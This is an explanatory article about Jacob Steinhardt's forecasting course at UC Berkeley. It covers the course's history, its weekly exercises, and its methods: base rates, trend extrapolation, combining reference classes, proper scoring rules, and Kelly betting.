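# Jacob Steinhardt's forecasting course at UC Berkeley

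## What was the course, and when was it taught?

In spring 2022, the University of California, Berkeley began offering a semester-long course in judgmental forecasting, the practice of putting probabilities on well-defined future events when data are scarce. The course first ran under a seminar number in the statistics department and later became a regular course called Forecasting. Students made predictions every week, some about everyday matters such as a basketball player's shots or how crowded the campus gym would be, and competed on a public leaderboard that the instructors also joined.

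Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician and machine-learning researcher, started the course. Two years earlier, he and Moritz Hardt had been the main instructors of *Data, Inference, and Decisions*, a Berkeley data science course.

### What counts as a forecast

In *Why Care About Forecasting?*, the second chapter of the lecture notes, Hernandez and Ding define a forecast as an estimate of how likely a clearly specified outcome is to happen by a given date. In one example, one of them spent two minutes looking at past scores of the Big Game, the annual football game against Stanford, and gave Berkeley a 60% chance of winning the next one. Another example gives an 80% chance of finishing the lecture itself in under six hours of work, with two hours already spent and a first draft written.

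A third shows why a low probability can matter. One of the authors joined the video-streaming startup Twitch in 2011 and gave it a 10% chance of being worth a billion dollars within five years. Investors at the time valued the company at roughly $50 million to $100 million. A 10% chance of a billion dollars is worth $100 million, so that unlikely outcome alone was worth at least as much as the company's price.

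When the answer is a number, the course asks for a range. Hernandez and Ding use "80% confidence interval" to mean a range that the forecaster thinks has an 80% chance of containing the true answer. In statistics classes, the phrase instead describes how often a procedure would capture the true value over many repeated samples. The course's version records what one person believes and needs no sample. Hernandez and Ding warn students not to aim for a range that is right every time, because anyone can do that by making the range enormous.

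Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Events that a calibrated forecaster gives a 90% chance happen nine times in ten, and her 80% intervals contain the answer four times in five. Nobody can check this until the questions resolve, meaning that someone settles them once the true answers are known. Resolution depends on careful wording. The worksheet *Inner Game of Forecasting* (2025) reprints a 2025 homework question that asked for the "% Full" reading on the gym's crowd meter at 8:30 a.m. on Wednesday, February 5. The question specified the meter for the weight rooms, which read 76, rather than the one for another fitness area. Without that clarification, two students could have forecast different numbers and both claimed to be right.

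### Ten data points or thirty

Steinhardt's course covers very little time-series modeling, which Berkeley teaches in Stat 153. That course covers trends, seasonal effects and autoregressive moving average models, which predict the next value in a series from its recent values and recent errors. *Course Overview*, the first chapter of the notes for Steinhardt's course, summarizes the difference in a table that contrasts estimation with calculation, and n ≤ 10 with n ≥ 30, where n is the number of data points. A forecaster with thirty or more closely related observations can rely largely on a model, but one with ten or fewer has to use loosely similar past cases and general knowledge of the world.

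The distinction is less clear than it looks in the table. The staff's main example is a forecast, made on January 17, 2022, of how many confirmed Covid cases would be reported a week later. Covid cases had a long daily series, which suits a time-series model. But reported cases also depend on how fast laboratories process tests, and San Francisco seems to have had a backlog early that month. A model based only on past case counts would have had no information about the backlog. The staff write that, after some initial calibration training, forecasts that miss badly usually do so because the forecaster overlooked something important, and only rarely because of a statistical error. The course therefore spends much of its time on finding relevant considerations.

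### From seminar number to catalogue entry

In early November 2021, Steinhardt was writing notes for a class that had not yet begun. The earliest dated classroom material is *Calibration Group Exercises* (2022), a worksheet for Friday, January 21, 2022, with the course number Stat 157/260.

The forecasting course was taught as Stat 157 and Stat 260, numbers the department uses for courses on varying topics. UC Berkeley's *Statistics (STAT)*, the department's course list for 2023–24, describes Stat 157 as a "Seminar on Topics in Probability and Statistics" whose subject changes from term to term. Recent subjects included Bayesian statistics and random matrix theory. Stat 260 is the graduate equivalent, which the department offers depending on student demand and who is free to teach. A department can use such numbers to try out a new course before committing to it. "Stat 157" in an old transcript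 or catalogue may therefore not refer to forecasting.

The course ran again under the same pair of numbers in spring 2023. The slides for the eighth lecture, *Combining Forecasts* (2023), are labeled with Steinhardt's name and that term. A surviving worksheet, *Reference Class Group Exercises* (2023), is dated "2/3/2022" at the top but belongs to 2023. Its instructions refer to "Friday, 2/3", and February 3 fell on a Friday in 2023 but on a Thursday in 2022. One of its questions is also about a television season released in January 2023.

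By spring 2024 the course had its own numbers, Stat 165 for undergraduates and Stat 265 for graduate students. UC Berkeley's course list shows only spring 2024 for each number but several terms for established courses, so this was very probably the first time the course ran under the new numbers. The three-unit course has three hours of lecture a week for 15 weeks. Students need a university course in probability and some familiarity with Python programming, or the instructor's consent. Undergraduates receive a letter grade and have an alternative to a final exam.

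According to the catalogue, students should learn to tell well-defined questions from poorly defined ones, give calibrated forecasts, revise them as news arrives, work in teams and use forecasts in decisions. The tools include Fermi estimates (rough calculations that multiply a few guessed quantities) and power laws, which describe quantities where a few huge cases dominate the total. In 2024–25, UC Berkeley's *Statistics*, which sets out the requirements for the undergraduate major, listed Forecasting among the electives, alongside the seminar it had grown out of.

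Spring 2025 is the last term with dated material, and it is unclear who taught the course that term. Steinhardt's *Zeroth and First Order Forecasting* (2025), the slides for the fourth lecture, includes the line "Slides credit: Jacob Steinhardt" but no lecturer's name. People do not usually credit themselves for their own slides, so someone else was probably teaching from his. The deck also lists trends "as of Jan. 2024", which suggests it was reused from the previous year. It is also unclear whether the course ran in 2026, since the latest dated item is the *Discussion 10 Worksheet* (2025), for a class on Friday, April 11, 2025.

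### A week in the course

The staff told students to treat forecasting like a sport, as something to practise rather than a set of facts to learn, and built the week around practice. Besides attending lectures, students did homework that combined several forecasting questions with exercises for that week's skill. Every forecast counted towards the competition. In Friday discussions, students spent an hour on a worksheet in groups of two or three and handed in whatever they had, finished or not, for participation points. Anyone who had arranged to be absent was supposed to spend an hour on the same worksheet alone.

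On the worksheet of January 21, 2022, for example, students had to give 80% confidence intervals for 25 quantities without using the internet, with space before each answer for reasoning and intermediate estimates. The quantities included the number of laboratory accidents involving SARS, Ebola or smallpox that Wikipedia records for the previous 20 years, the percentage of federal criminal defendants who go to trial, the weight of the Great Pyramid's stone blocks, and the number of cases of spontaneous human combustion that appeared in medical journals between 1600 and 1900.

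None of these questions is about the future. This is convenient, and may be deliberate, because staff can check the intervals against known answers straight away. A perfectly calibrated student who answered all 25 questions would expect about 20 of her intervals to contain the truth, though if the errors were independent she would often get anywhere from 18 to 22 by chance. Staff asked absent students to attempt at least ten questions, and chance has a proportionally larger effect on a set of ten. Students could discover gross overconfidence in one Friday session, but to make finer adjustments they needed many more questions, which they got in the weekly homework.

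Two weeks into the 2023 course, the questions had moved on to the near future. For homework, students forecast how many club tables there would be on Upper Sproul, a campus plaza, at 1 p.m. on February 1. Course staff counted 59. Two days later, the Friday groups reviewed their forecasts, comparing approaches and discussing what they would do differently. On the same worksheet, they then turned to a question from the next homework about how many three-pointers Stephen Curry would attempt in the Golden State Warriors' game against the Los Angeles Lakers on February 11. Staff supplied his general three-point statistics, his record against the Lakers and his most recent games. Each was a possible reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to learn from, and the groups had to decide how to use them.

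The pattern lasted. In *Inner Game of Forecasting*, two years later, groups did the same kind of post-mortem on the gym question. This time the staff asked them to separate the parts of the forecast: perhaps the breakdown of the problem was sound but one intermediate number was poor, or the central guess was good and the interval too wide. Before that, students had to place eight statements on a "likelihood thermometer" according to how true they felt, with at most 20 seconds for each. One was that 57 is a prime number. (It is 3 × 19.)

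### The lecture notes

The notes have 18 chapters. The first two give an overview and explain why forecasting matters. Chapters 3 to 7 cover scoring rules, estimation, forecasts that assume no change or a steady trend, base rates and reference classes, and "The 'Other' Option". Chapter 8 is a reading on the inner game of forecasting. Chapters 9 and 10 cover combining forecasts. The remaining chapters cover common probability distributions, prioritizing information, turning considerations into probabilities, cognitive biases, information hygiene, how beliefs should change across time, independence assumptions, and Kelly betting.

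Steinhardt had help with the writing. Danny Hernandez and Frances Ding wrote the second chapter, and Jean-Stanislas Denain co-wrote the last two. Denain was a doctoral student in statistics. On his web page, he names Steinhardt as his adviser and lists machine-learning papers with both Steinhardt and Ding.

*Independence Assumptions*, by Denain and Steinhardt, has only the words "Notes tbd" under the title of chapter 17. The gap is awkward because wrongly assuming independence is the only pitfall the catalogue entry names. The lecture may have gone ahead without written notes.

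Chapter 18, *Kelly Betting* by Denain and Steinhardt, is nearly complete and shows how mathematical the course could get. It covers how much a person should stake on a favourable but risky bet. Suppose that each day for 100 days you can stake a fraction α of your wealth on a fair coin. Heads returns three times the stake, and tails returns nothing, so heads multiplies your wealth by 1 + 2α and tails by 1 − α. Staking everything each day gives the highest expected wealth, but a single tails leaves you with nothing, and the chance of avoiding tails for 100 days is (1/2)^100.

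The chapter looks at the typical outcome instead. With 50 heads and 50 tails, wealth grows by a factor of [(1 + 2α)(1 − α)]^50. This is largest at α = 1/4, where each pair of heads and tails multiplies wealth by 9/8, for a total of about 360 times the starting sum over the 100 days. For a bet that pays b times the stake with probability p and loses the stake with probability q = 1 − p, the best fraction to bet is α = p − q/b. With p = 1/2 and b = 2, this again gives 1/4. The formula connects the chapter to the rest of the course because it requires a value for p, which in most real bets has to be forecast.

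A separate edition from spring 2024 includes the simulations that are marked "TODO" in this chapter. *Kelly Betting* (Shah, Denain and Steinhardt, 2024) simulates a bettor who stakes 80% of her wealth on the same coin every day. After 100 days, the median result is about six quadrillionths of the original sum, even though every bet was in her favour. Another run uses a stake of minus ten times wealth, apparently left over from testing, and ends in an error warning. The chapter is number 20 in this edition rather than 18, so the notes had grown in the meantime.

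### Was it the first of its kind?

In *Course Overview*, the staff told the 2022 students that, as far as they knew, the course was "the first class of its kind offered anywhere in the world". Whether that is true depends on what "its kind" means, because training in forecasting already existed. Hernandez and Ding themselves cite a one-hour training from the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research and about two hours of calibration practice from Douglas Hubbard. A commenter on *Jacob Steinhardt's forecasting course lecture notes*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that a couple of organisations were giving classroom or workshop training. These are not university courses, however, and the staff emphasised that students would train the skills systematically over an extended period.

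The closest known rival is a computer-science course at the University of Massachusetts, which Domke describes in *Making Predictions*. It covers guessing and its cognitive biases, whether some people are unusually good at prediction, how to combine their judgments, and prediction markets, where people trade on outcomes for money. These topics overlap heavily with the Berkeley syllabus, but Domke's description is undated, so it doesn't show which course came first. The staff's claim may well be right for a semester-long university course built around weekly forecasts, but it rests on what they happened to know.

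## How did students learn to turn a few facts into a probability?

In *Course Overview*, the staff divide forecasting into three steps: form a worldview, list considerations, and combine them into a probability. Their example is again the forecast of confirmed Covid cases for January 24, 2022. A forecaster who knew little about Covid would first read about how epidemics behave, including SEIR models (which track people as they go from susceptible to exposed, infectious and recovered), herd immunity, how people change their behavior when cases rise, and the supply chain behind a test result. She would then list considerations specific to this number, such as the latest count, how fast it is changing, and any reason confirmed cases might diverge from real infections. Finally, she would go through the possible outcomes and rate how likely each one is. The staff admit that this takes "a lot of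 intuition", and most of the course's methods give the forecaster a sensible number to start from.

### Last time's number, or the current trend

The simplest starting number is whatever happened last time. Steinhardt describes a student who adds up the time each problem on a homework assignment should take and expects to need seven hours, although the last three assignments took between 12 and 16. This is the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long one's own plans will take. Doubling or tripling the estimate helps, but averaging the times for the last few similar tasks is better. Steinhardt calls this a zeroth-order approximation because it assumes the quantity stays constant.

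Forecasting from a past figure can work even where people expect a big change. Students had to guess how many people the Trump administration deported in 2018. It deported 337,287, only 1.5% more than the 332,227 deported in 2016, Obama's last full year. Border apprehensions, by contrast, can change rapidly. Before relying on last year's figure for a government statistic, Steinhardt would check how volatile the statistic has been and how much direct control the executive has over it.

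A first-order approximation assumes that the current rate of change continues. The linear version adds the same amount each day, and the log-linear version adds the same percentage. If cases rise from 100 to 120 in one day, the linear forecast for ten days later is 320 and the log-linear forecast is about 743.

In February 2020, someone forecasting April could have assumed that the world, the number of free intensive-care beds, or the number of Covid cases would stay the same. Steinhardt thinks most people would have rejected the assumption about cases but still acted as if the world would stay the same. Extending the trend in cases was the better strategy, but the forecast depended on whether the scale was linear or logarithmic. British cases were flat until February 23 and then began to rise. A straight line fitted to the data from February 15 to 25 adds about 0.002 cases per million people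 a day, or roughly one case a week for the whole country. A log-linear fit was also poor for most of February, but it was much better from the end of the month to mid-March. A trend line through the number of free beds would have predicted almost no change, so a forecaster had to extend the trend in cases and use it to estimate the effect on hospitals.

Fast trends eventually hit limits. Tesla's revenue grew about 50% a year from 2015 to 2020, and at that rate the company would account for more than half of the US economy by 2035. Early Covid cases doubled about every 4.5 days, fast enough to infect everyone on Earth within four months. Forecasters can infer from such limits that a trend must slow, but they can't infer when. Steinhardt thinks most people underestimate how long trends last, and as of early 2022 he would have expected Tesla's to last another five years. An S-shaped curve suits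 a quantity with an obvious ceiling, such as accuracy on an AI benchmark. He thinks it fits many other cases less well, because growth often slows without stopping.

A trend in one quantity can also conflict with stability in another. Rising Covid cases were incompatible with an unchanged number of lockdowns, and the trend in cases was the better guide. For Tesla, Steinhardt guesses that a stable US economy is the better assumption. He leaves students to find a general rule for choosing between the two.

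### Would Joe Biden still be president?

Many questions have no trend line to extend. Steinhardt gave an example on November 3, 2021, in *Base Rates and Reference Classes*, a blog post of notes for his upcoming course. He asked how likely it was that Joe Biden would be president on November 1, 2024.

He began with base rates, or how often the outcome had occurred in similar past cases. Presidents had completed 49 of 58 terms, or 84%. But Biden had already served 288 days, and five of the nine unfinished terms had ended sooner than that. Excluding those five gives 49 of 53, or 92%. Biden was 78, and an actuarial table put his chance of dying at about 5.1% in a year, or roughly 15% over three years.

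Steinhardt estimated the risk of each way Biden's term could end early, so that he could account for age without ignoring everything else. He cut the 15% risk of natural death to 9% because rich people live longer. Assassins had killed four presidents in 58 terms (7%), but only one of the four after day 288 of a term (1.7%), so he settled on 3.5%. He gave resignation, impeachment and the collapse of the presidency a combined 2%. The risks totaled 14.5%, which left an 85.5% chance that Biden would complete his term. The betting site PredictIt put the chance of resignation alone at 22%. Steinhardt wrote that he felt confused about this, but he kept his 2%.

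Steinhardt's estimate changed as he reused the example. The later chapter of the lecture notes, also called *Base Rates and Reference Classes*, replaces the eyeballed adjustment with a calculation from mortality rates at different incomes. Biden's risk of natural death becomes 70% of the baseline instead of 60%, and his chance of staying in office falls slightly, to 84%. In the slides for the 2024 course, *Base Rates and Reference Classes*, Steinhardt (2024) gives 15% as the death rate *per year* for a 78-year-old, cuts it to 9%, and then extends it over the 34 months from January 2022 to get about 25%. Biden's chance of staying in office drops much further, to 69.5%.

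The slide is wrong. The Social Security Administration's *Actuarial Life Table* for 2023 gives a 78-year-old man a 4.5% chance of dying within a year, and the yearly risk does not reach 15% until about age 90. Steinhardt had apparently mistaken his three-year figure for a yearly one and then extended it a second time. In the table, 44,998 of every 53,477 men alive at 79 reach 82, so about 16% die over three years, or about 15% over 34 months. The 60% adjustment turns that 15% back into 9%, which returns the sum to the original answer.

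| | Post, 2021 | Chapter | Slides, 2024 | Slides, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural death | 9% | 10.5% | 25% | 9% |
| Assassination | 3.5% | 3.5% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Resignation, impeachment, end of the presidency | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Still president | 85.5% | 84% | 69.5% | 85.5% |

Biden was still president on November 1, 2024. *Introduction to Forecasting the 2024 US Elections* (2024) recounts that he dropped out of the race on July 21, but the question was only whether he would hold the office. The main reason to prefer 85.5% to 69.5% is that its arithmetic is correct. The outcome adds only very weak evidence, because both forecasts made it likely.

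Steinhardt noted that splitting the question left him with a tiny sample of assassinations and several arbitrary choices that could let in his own biases. As a warning, he cites an article that gave Donald Trump a 3% chance of winning the 2016 election. Its reference class was candidates who make good copy for the media but who, "let's be real, could never be president". That definition ruled out anyone who could win, so the base rate was zero, which the article raised to 3% because Trump was polling well. Steinhardt advises students to use the simplest classes they can find and adjust only for important, objective factors such as age, or to average over many ways of defining the class.

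A better base rate doesn't always fix the problem. The election forecaster Nate Silver, who had underrated Trump's chance of winning the Republican nomination, later argued that his starting probability should have been 10–12%. Wang (2016), in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, argued instead that the data had pointed towards Trump for a long time and that Silver had gone beyond them. If Wang is right, following the data would have helped Silver more than choosing a better set of past candidates.

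### Events that have never happened

If an event has never happened, its base rate is zero, which is rarely a sensible forecast. Steinhardt teaches a rule of thumb: after n opportunities without the event, give it a probability of 1/(n + 2) at the next one. By this rule, someone who was late to her first two meetings has a 1/4 chance of being on time for the third.

The rule is a special case of Laplace's rule of succession, which gives (s + 1)/(n + 2) after s successes in n trials. Laplace's formula follows from Bayes' rule if the trials are independent and share one unknown probability of success, and if every value of that probability between 0 and 1 is equally likely at the start.

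The starting assumption works poorly when there are few trials. With n = 0 the rule gives 1/2, so George Washington would have had a 50% chance of resigning. Steinhardt would have guessed 25%. He therefore generalizes the rule to 1/(n + 1/p), where p is the probability before any trials. With p = 1/4, the chance is 25% for Washington and 20% for John Adams, because one president had by then served without resigning. Setting p = 1/2 gives the original rule. The change replaces the uniform starting distribution with a Beta(1, 1/p − 1) distribution, which favours small probabilities when p is below 1/2. The choice of p matters less as trials accumulate. If none of 45 presidents had resigned, the original rule would give 1/47 and the version with p = 1/4 would give 1/49.

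Both rules leave open what counts as an opportunity. One exercise asks how likely it is that France and the United States will fight each other within a year. In 2021, a student who counted peaceful years since 1945 would have got 1/78, and one who counted from 1800 would have got 1/223. A count starting slightly earlier would have included the Quasi-War, an undeclared naval war between the two countries, so the event would no longer have been unprecedented.

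Constant probability is another weak assumption. If the technology is improving, decades without fully self-driving cars are weak evidence about next year. In a report that Steinhardt recommends, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson applies Laplace's rule to the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI). He found "severe problems" with the calculation and developed a wider family of rules, in which the forecaster also chooses the first-trial probability and the date from which to start counting. As Epoch AI's *Grokking Semi-informative Priors* explains, these rules still treat each calendar year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success.

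### The outcomes nobody listed

Forecasters can also go wrong by overlooking possible outcomes before they assign any numbers. While preparing for the class, the staff had to predict which NBA player would average the most points per game in one week of October 2021. In *The "Other" Option*, Steinhardt recalls naming five stars and leaving 23% for everyone else. Neither the winner, Ja Morant, nor the runner-up was on the list. Steinhardt now thinks he should have given "other" 60–70%.

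He could have seen this by counting. The league has 30 teams, so five names covered a sixth of the teams' best players. According to the 2025 slides for *The "Other" Option*, LeBron James had the lowest chance of the five, at 12%. If the best players on the other 25 teams were each half as likely as James to come first, they would hold 66% of the total probability. The course teaches this as the MECE principle ("mutually exclusive and collectively exhaustive"), which means dividing the possible outcomes into groups that don't overlap and giving each group a probability. Steinhardt tried it with made-up ratios. He supposed that a star was three times as likely to come first as another team's best player, and that the teams' best players were on average four times as likely as their second-best. With those ratios, the five stars had a 30% chance between them.

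He also wrote a script to check the previous season. In 8 of its first 18 weeks (44%), the week's leader was outside the season's top six scorers. That figure probably understates the chance of "other", because he picked the six after seeing the whole season's results. A single week is also very noisy. A top player's weekly total had a standard deviation of about 30 points, while the winning margins in three sample weeks were 12, 2 and 1.

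"Other" sometimes deserves only a small probability. For the box office on one November weekend in 2021, only about ten films were in contention and most trailed far behind, so Steinhardt thought everything outside the top three might deserve as little as 1%. Yes/no questions can also have outcomes that are easy to miss. Misha Yagudin, a top-ranked forecaster who commented on the chapter, once had to predict whether Saudi Arabia would cancel the Hajj pilgrimage because of the coronavirus. His group asked whether there were other solutions and found several plausible ones between cancelling and going ahead.

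### When one cause moves everything

By spring 2024, Denain, Steinhardt and Shah had written the missing chapter on independence. It opens with five groups of students estimating the chance that Steinhardt would eat cereal the next day, and the chance that he would eat it at least once in the next week. One group said 25% and 70%. If the days were independent, a 25% daily chance would mean 87% over a week. Another group said 5% and 10%, and with independent days the weekly chance would be 30%. Only the group that said 20% and 80% was close to the independent answer, which is 79%. The lower weekly estimates make sense because the days share a hidden cause, which is whether Steinhardt likes cereal.

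The same mistake can make an upset look almost impossible. Steinhardt reports that a simple model of the 2016 US election gave Hillary Clinton more than a 99% chance of winning. The model took the polls in each state, added a separate random error for each state, and simulated the election many times. Correcting for each pollster's known lean often left the figure above 99%, because this didn't account for errors that affect every pollster at once, such as when one side's voters are less willing to answer. The polls turned out to have a shared error of about 2%, within the historical range.

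Suppose a candidate has a 20% chance of losing each of five states in an upset. If the states are independent, she loses all five about once in 3,000 elections. If one polling error drives all five results, she could lose them all in as many as one election in five. Simply Statistics' *Not all forecasters got it wrong* (2016) makes the same point about Trump's victory, that the chance of several upsets together was much higher than the product of their separate chances. The post credits Silver's site, FiveThirtyEight, with doing much better than other forecasters.

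The other example is the 2008 financial crisis. Banks pooled risky mortgages and sold slices of the pool, with the junior slices taking the first losses. The senior slices looked safe enough for retirement accounts on the assumption that defaults were mostly independent, and investment banks borrowed heavily to buy more of them. Then a national fall in house prices caused many defaults at once. Some models did include correlation, but they used a form (the Gaussian copula) in which an extreme loss on one loan barely raised the chance of an extreme loss on another. The course taught students to ask "what could change all of these at once?", include that shared cause in any simulation, and check how often similar things have gone wrong together before.

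### Combining five countries

In 2022, Steinhardt used Biden as an example again, this time forecasting as if from the start of Biden's term, to show students what to do when several reference classes disagree. To estimate how likely a national leader is to die in office in a given year, he counted deaths in five countries, both over a long historical record and since 1970. He counted one Canadian prime minister who resigned because of illness as half a death.

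| Country | Whole record | Weight | Assumed bias | Since 1970 | Weight | Assumed bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US | 8/233 years (3.4%) | 5 | 1.6 points | 0/52 years (0%) | 20 | 0 |
| Canada | 2.5/144 (1.7%) | 4 | 0.8 | 0/52 (0%) | 16 | 0 |
| UK | 4/222 (1.8%) | 4 | 0.8 | 0/52 (0%) | 16 | 0 |
| France | 4/222 (1.8%) | 3.5 | 0.8 | 1/52 (1.9%) | 14 | 0 |
| Spain | 4/222 (1.8%) | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2/52 (3.8%) | 2 | 2.0 |

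His first method was to make up the weights. He gave the United States the most weight and Spain very little, and counted each country's recent record four times as heavily as its whole record. The weighted average is 0.86% a year, although the slide shows 0.8%.

Simple weighting ignores something the class already knew, which is that the whole record should overstate today's risk. The second method therefore treats each class as a noisy and possibly biased measurement of the true rate π. For class j, let x_j be the observed rate (deaths divided by N_j years), Δ_j the amount by which the class probably overstates π, and σ_j² the uncertainty about how well the class matches the case at hand. The estimate is

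π = Σ [(x_j − Δ_j) / s_j²] ÷ Σ [1 / s_j²], where s_j² = σ_j² + x_j(1 − x_j)/(N_j − 1).

The method subtracts each class's assumed bias, then weights the class by the inverse of its variance. The second term in s_j² is sampling noise, which shrinks as the number of years grows. For a country with no deaths, this term would be zero, which would wrongly treat 52 years without a death as proof that leaders never die. Steinhardt therefore suggests a small adjustment of about half a death to one death. The result is 0.64% a year.

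In *Combining Forecasts (Part 2)*, Steinhardt and Jagadeesan prove that inverse-variance weights are the best choice if the estimates are unbiased and their errors independent. A weighted average then has variance Σ w_j²σ_j², and minimizing this while the weights sum to 1 gives w_j proportional to 1/σ_j². An estimate with twice the standard deviation of another therefore gets a quarter as much weight. Errors are seldom independent in practice, so Steinhardt and Jagadeesan lean towards weights nearer to 1/σ_j, though they are not very confident that this is right.

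The deaths and years in this calculation are data, but the choice of countries, the 1970 cutoff, and every bias Δ_j and variance σ_j² are judgments. The biases matter most. Setting them all to zero and keeping the same variances gives 1.2% a year instead of 0.64%. For Spain's whole record, the assumed bias is larger than the observed rate, so the corrected death rate is slightly below zero. The classes also violate the independence assumption, because every death since 1970 is counted in the whole record too.

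A larger problem is that neither method accounts for age. At 0.64% a year, the chance of dying in office during a four-year term is about 2.5%. By the official life table, about 20% of men aged 78 die within four years, and Steinhardt's adjustment for income, which multiplies that by 60%, still leaves 12%. The choice of reference class changes the answer far more than the choice between made-up weights and a Gaussian model.

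Steinhardt recommends practising the formula until it informs one's intuition, and then mostly using intuitive weights. He gives the example of a staff forecast on whether *Will*, an autobiography, would be among Amazon's three best-selling nonfiction books in a week of November 2021. He got 30% by intuitively weighting four small reference classes, 34% with the formula, and 36% after allowing for the overlap between the classes. Another staff member, who had noticed that autobiographies often stay in the top three for a while and that this one had been unusually popular, gave a probability well above 50%. The book made the top three.

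## How were forecasts scored, and does such training work?

The staff needed a way to score weekly forecasts so they could rank students. In *Scoring Rules*, the third chapter of the notes, Zhang and Ding start with two obvious methods that fail. In the first, students bet one point at even odds on each event. A student who knows that an event has a 60% chance and one who thinks it is certain will both bet on yes, so they always get the same score. In the second, students state a probability and earn that many points if the event happens, or one minus that probability if it doesn't. A student who believes the chance is 60% and reports q expects 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q points, so she does best by reporting 100%.

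A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Someone who believes 70% and reports 70% has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If she reports 90% instead, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25. In general, a person who believes p and reports q has an expected score of p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The Brier score is proper because only the second term depends on her report, and that term is zero only when q = p.

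Zhang and Ding add the squared gaps for "yes" and "no", which doubles these figures to 0.42 and 0.50, then reverse the sign so that higher is better. These changes don't affect who wins.

The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened, so higher scores are better. If it snows, a student who gave snow a 30% chance gets about −1.2, and one who gave it 10% gets −2.3. Someone who believes the chance is 70% expects −0.61 by reporting 70% and −0.76 by reporting 90%. The log score penalizes false certainty much more than the Brier score does. The *Scores FAQ* of Metaculus, a forecasting website, gives the example of moving from 99% to 99.9%, which raises the log score by 0.009 if the forecaster is right and lowers it by 2.3 if she is wrong. The same move worsens her Brier score by less than 0.02 if she is wrong.

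Zhang and Ding also derive the two rules. Let f(x) be the score for giving probability x to the outcome that happened. Someone who believes p and reports x expects a score of p·f(x) + (1 − p)·f(1 − x). For honesty to maximize this, the slope must be zero at x = p, which requires p·f′(p) = (1 − p)·f′(1 − p). Setting f′(p) = 1 − p makes both sides p(1 − p) and gives the Brier rule, while f′(p) = 1/p makes both sides 1 and gives the log rule.

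### Scoring a range

Many of the homework questions asked for an 80% confidence interval, but the published notes and slides don't seem to explain how the staff scored these intervals. Just counting how many contained the correct answer would not work, because a student could get exactly 80% by giving eight absurdly wide ranges out of ten and two that were sure to miss.

One proper rule for 80% ranges adds the width of the range to ten times the distance by which the answer falls outside it, and the lowest total wins. Raising the upper end by one unit always adds one point for width, but it removes up to ten penalty points if the answer lies above the range. Raising it is therefore worthwhile until the chance of an answer above the range falls to 10%. The same applies at the lower end, so the best range leaves a 10% chance on each side. On the gym question, where the meter read 76, a range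 of 60–80 would score 20 for its width. A range of 65–75 would also score 20, with ten points for width and ten for missing by one. *A Proper Scoring Rule for Confidence Intervals*, an online post, describes a rule of this type for 90% ranges and recommends measuring on a logarithmic scale, so that the lower end still matters when the upper end is very large.

### Why averaging helps

Suppose one student gives an event a 90% chance, another gives it 50%, and it happens. Their Brier scores are 0.01 and 0.25, an average of 0.13. If they had both submitted their mean forecast of 70%, they would have scored 0.09. For any two forecasts p and q of an event that happens,

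½[(1 − p)² + (1 − q)²] ≥ (1 − (p + q)/2)².

The gap is exactly ((p − q)/2)² whether or not the event happens, so averaging helps more when people disagree more. Steinhardt's slides from 2023, 2024 and 2025 have the inequality reversed. *Combining Forecasts (Part 1)*, the written notes by Steinhardt and Jagadeesan, has it right.

The mean forecast is guaranteed to score at least as well as the forecasters do on average, but the best of them can easily beat it. Steinhardt and Jagadeesan tested it on the spring 2022 class. The mean beat 67.8% of students on a single question and 91.5% over five questions. These percentages fit a group of 59. A student who is lucky on one question is unlikely to stay lucky, while the mean is seldom far off. In the notes, the median beat only 68.4% of students over the five questions, but in the slides it is at the 86th percentile, so the figure in the notes may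 have two digits swapped. Five questions are too few to tell which kind of average is best.

Averaging guesses doesn't remove an error that everybody shares. In a 2025 class exercise, ten people guessed the atomic number of cadmium, which is 48, and nine guessed too high. The plain average was 62.5. Weighting each guess by the inverse square of the width of its 80% interval lowered the average to 55.2, but this was partly luck. One person guessed 40 with an interval only 10 wide, and that guess received 40% of the weight. If the interval was centered on the guess, it ran from 35 to 45 and didn't contain the right answer.

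The course also taught the Delphi method, in which people forecast alone, share their reasoning, revise, and then average the results. Forecasting alone first keeps one confident person from setting everyone's starting point.

Ranges are harder to combine. If one forecaster says 10–20 and another says 40–50, averaging the ends gives 25–35, which neither thought likely. Steinhardt and Jagadeesan suggest choosing a center, then placing each end of the combined range at the root-mean-square distance from the center to the forecasters' corresponding ends. With a center of 30, this gives about 14–46, which is wide because the forecasters disagree.

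### Betting and the log score

The log score can also be interpreted in terms of money through the Kelly formula, α = p − q/b, which gives the fraction of one's wealth to bet. Shah and colleagues derive the formula by maximizing the expected logarithm of wealth.

Suppose a prediction market sells a share for r dollars that pays $1 if an event happens, so the market's probability is r. If a bettor's own probability p is higher than r, the Kelly stake is a fraction (p − r)/(1 − r) of her wealth. Winning multiplies her wealth by p/r, and losing multiplies it by (1 − p)/(1 − r). Either way, the logarithm of her wealth changes by her log score minus the market's. Georgia Tech's *Log-Optimality, Kelly Betting, and Universal Portfolios* (2026), notes for a lecture on sequence prediction, uses Kelly's horse-racing example to motivate this kind of scoring.

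Suppose shares cost 50 cents and the true chance is 70%. A bettor who believes the chance is 70% stakes 40% of her wealth, and over many such bets her wealth typically grows by about 8.6% a bet. A bettor who thinks it is 90% stakes 80%, and his wealth typically shrinks by about 7% a bet, even though he is right that the shares are underpriced.

### Does a leaderboard reward boldness?

Proper scoring rules reward honesty in people who want the best expected score, but a student who wants to come first can gain by exaggerating. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and one student reports 90% while everyone else reports 70%. Her expected score is worse (0.25 against 0.21), but she has a 70% chance of beating the whole class.

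More questions weaken the temptation. If she does the same on a series of independent 70% events, she finishes ahead only if more than four-fifths of them happen. The chance of that is about 17% over five questions and 4% over 50. But in a class of 59 equally good forecasters, each has less than a 2% chance of coming first, so even 4% might tempt someone who cares only about winning. Real students would disagree with one another, and several might gamble at once, so these figures only illustrate the incentive. The course staff presented the leaderboard as a way to motivate students, and it may have done only that for most of them.

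Young notes in *Scoring Rules* that ranking people by average Brier score encourages them to forecast only on questions where they expect to beat their current average. Homework largely avoids this because everyone gets the same questions.

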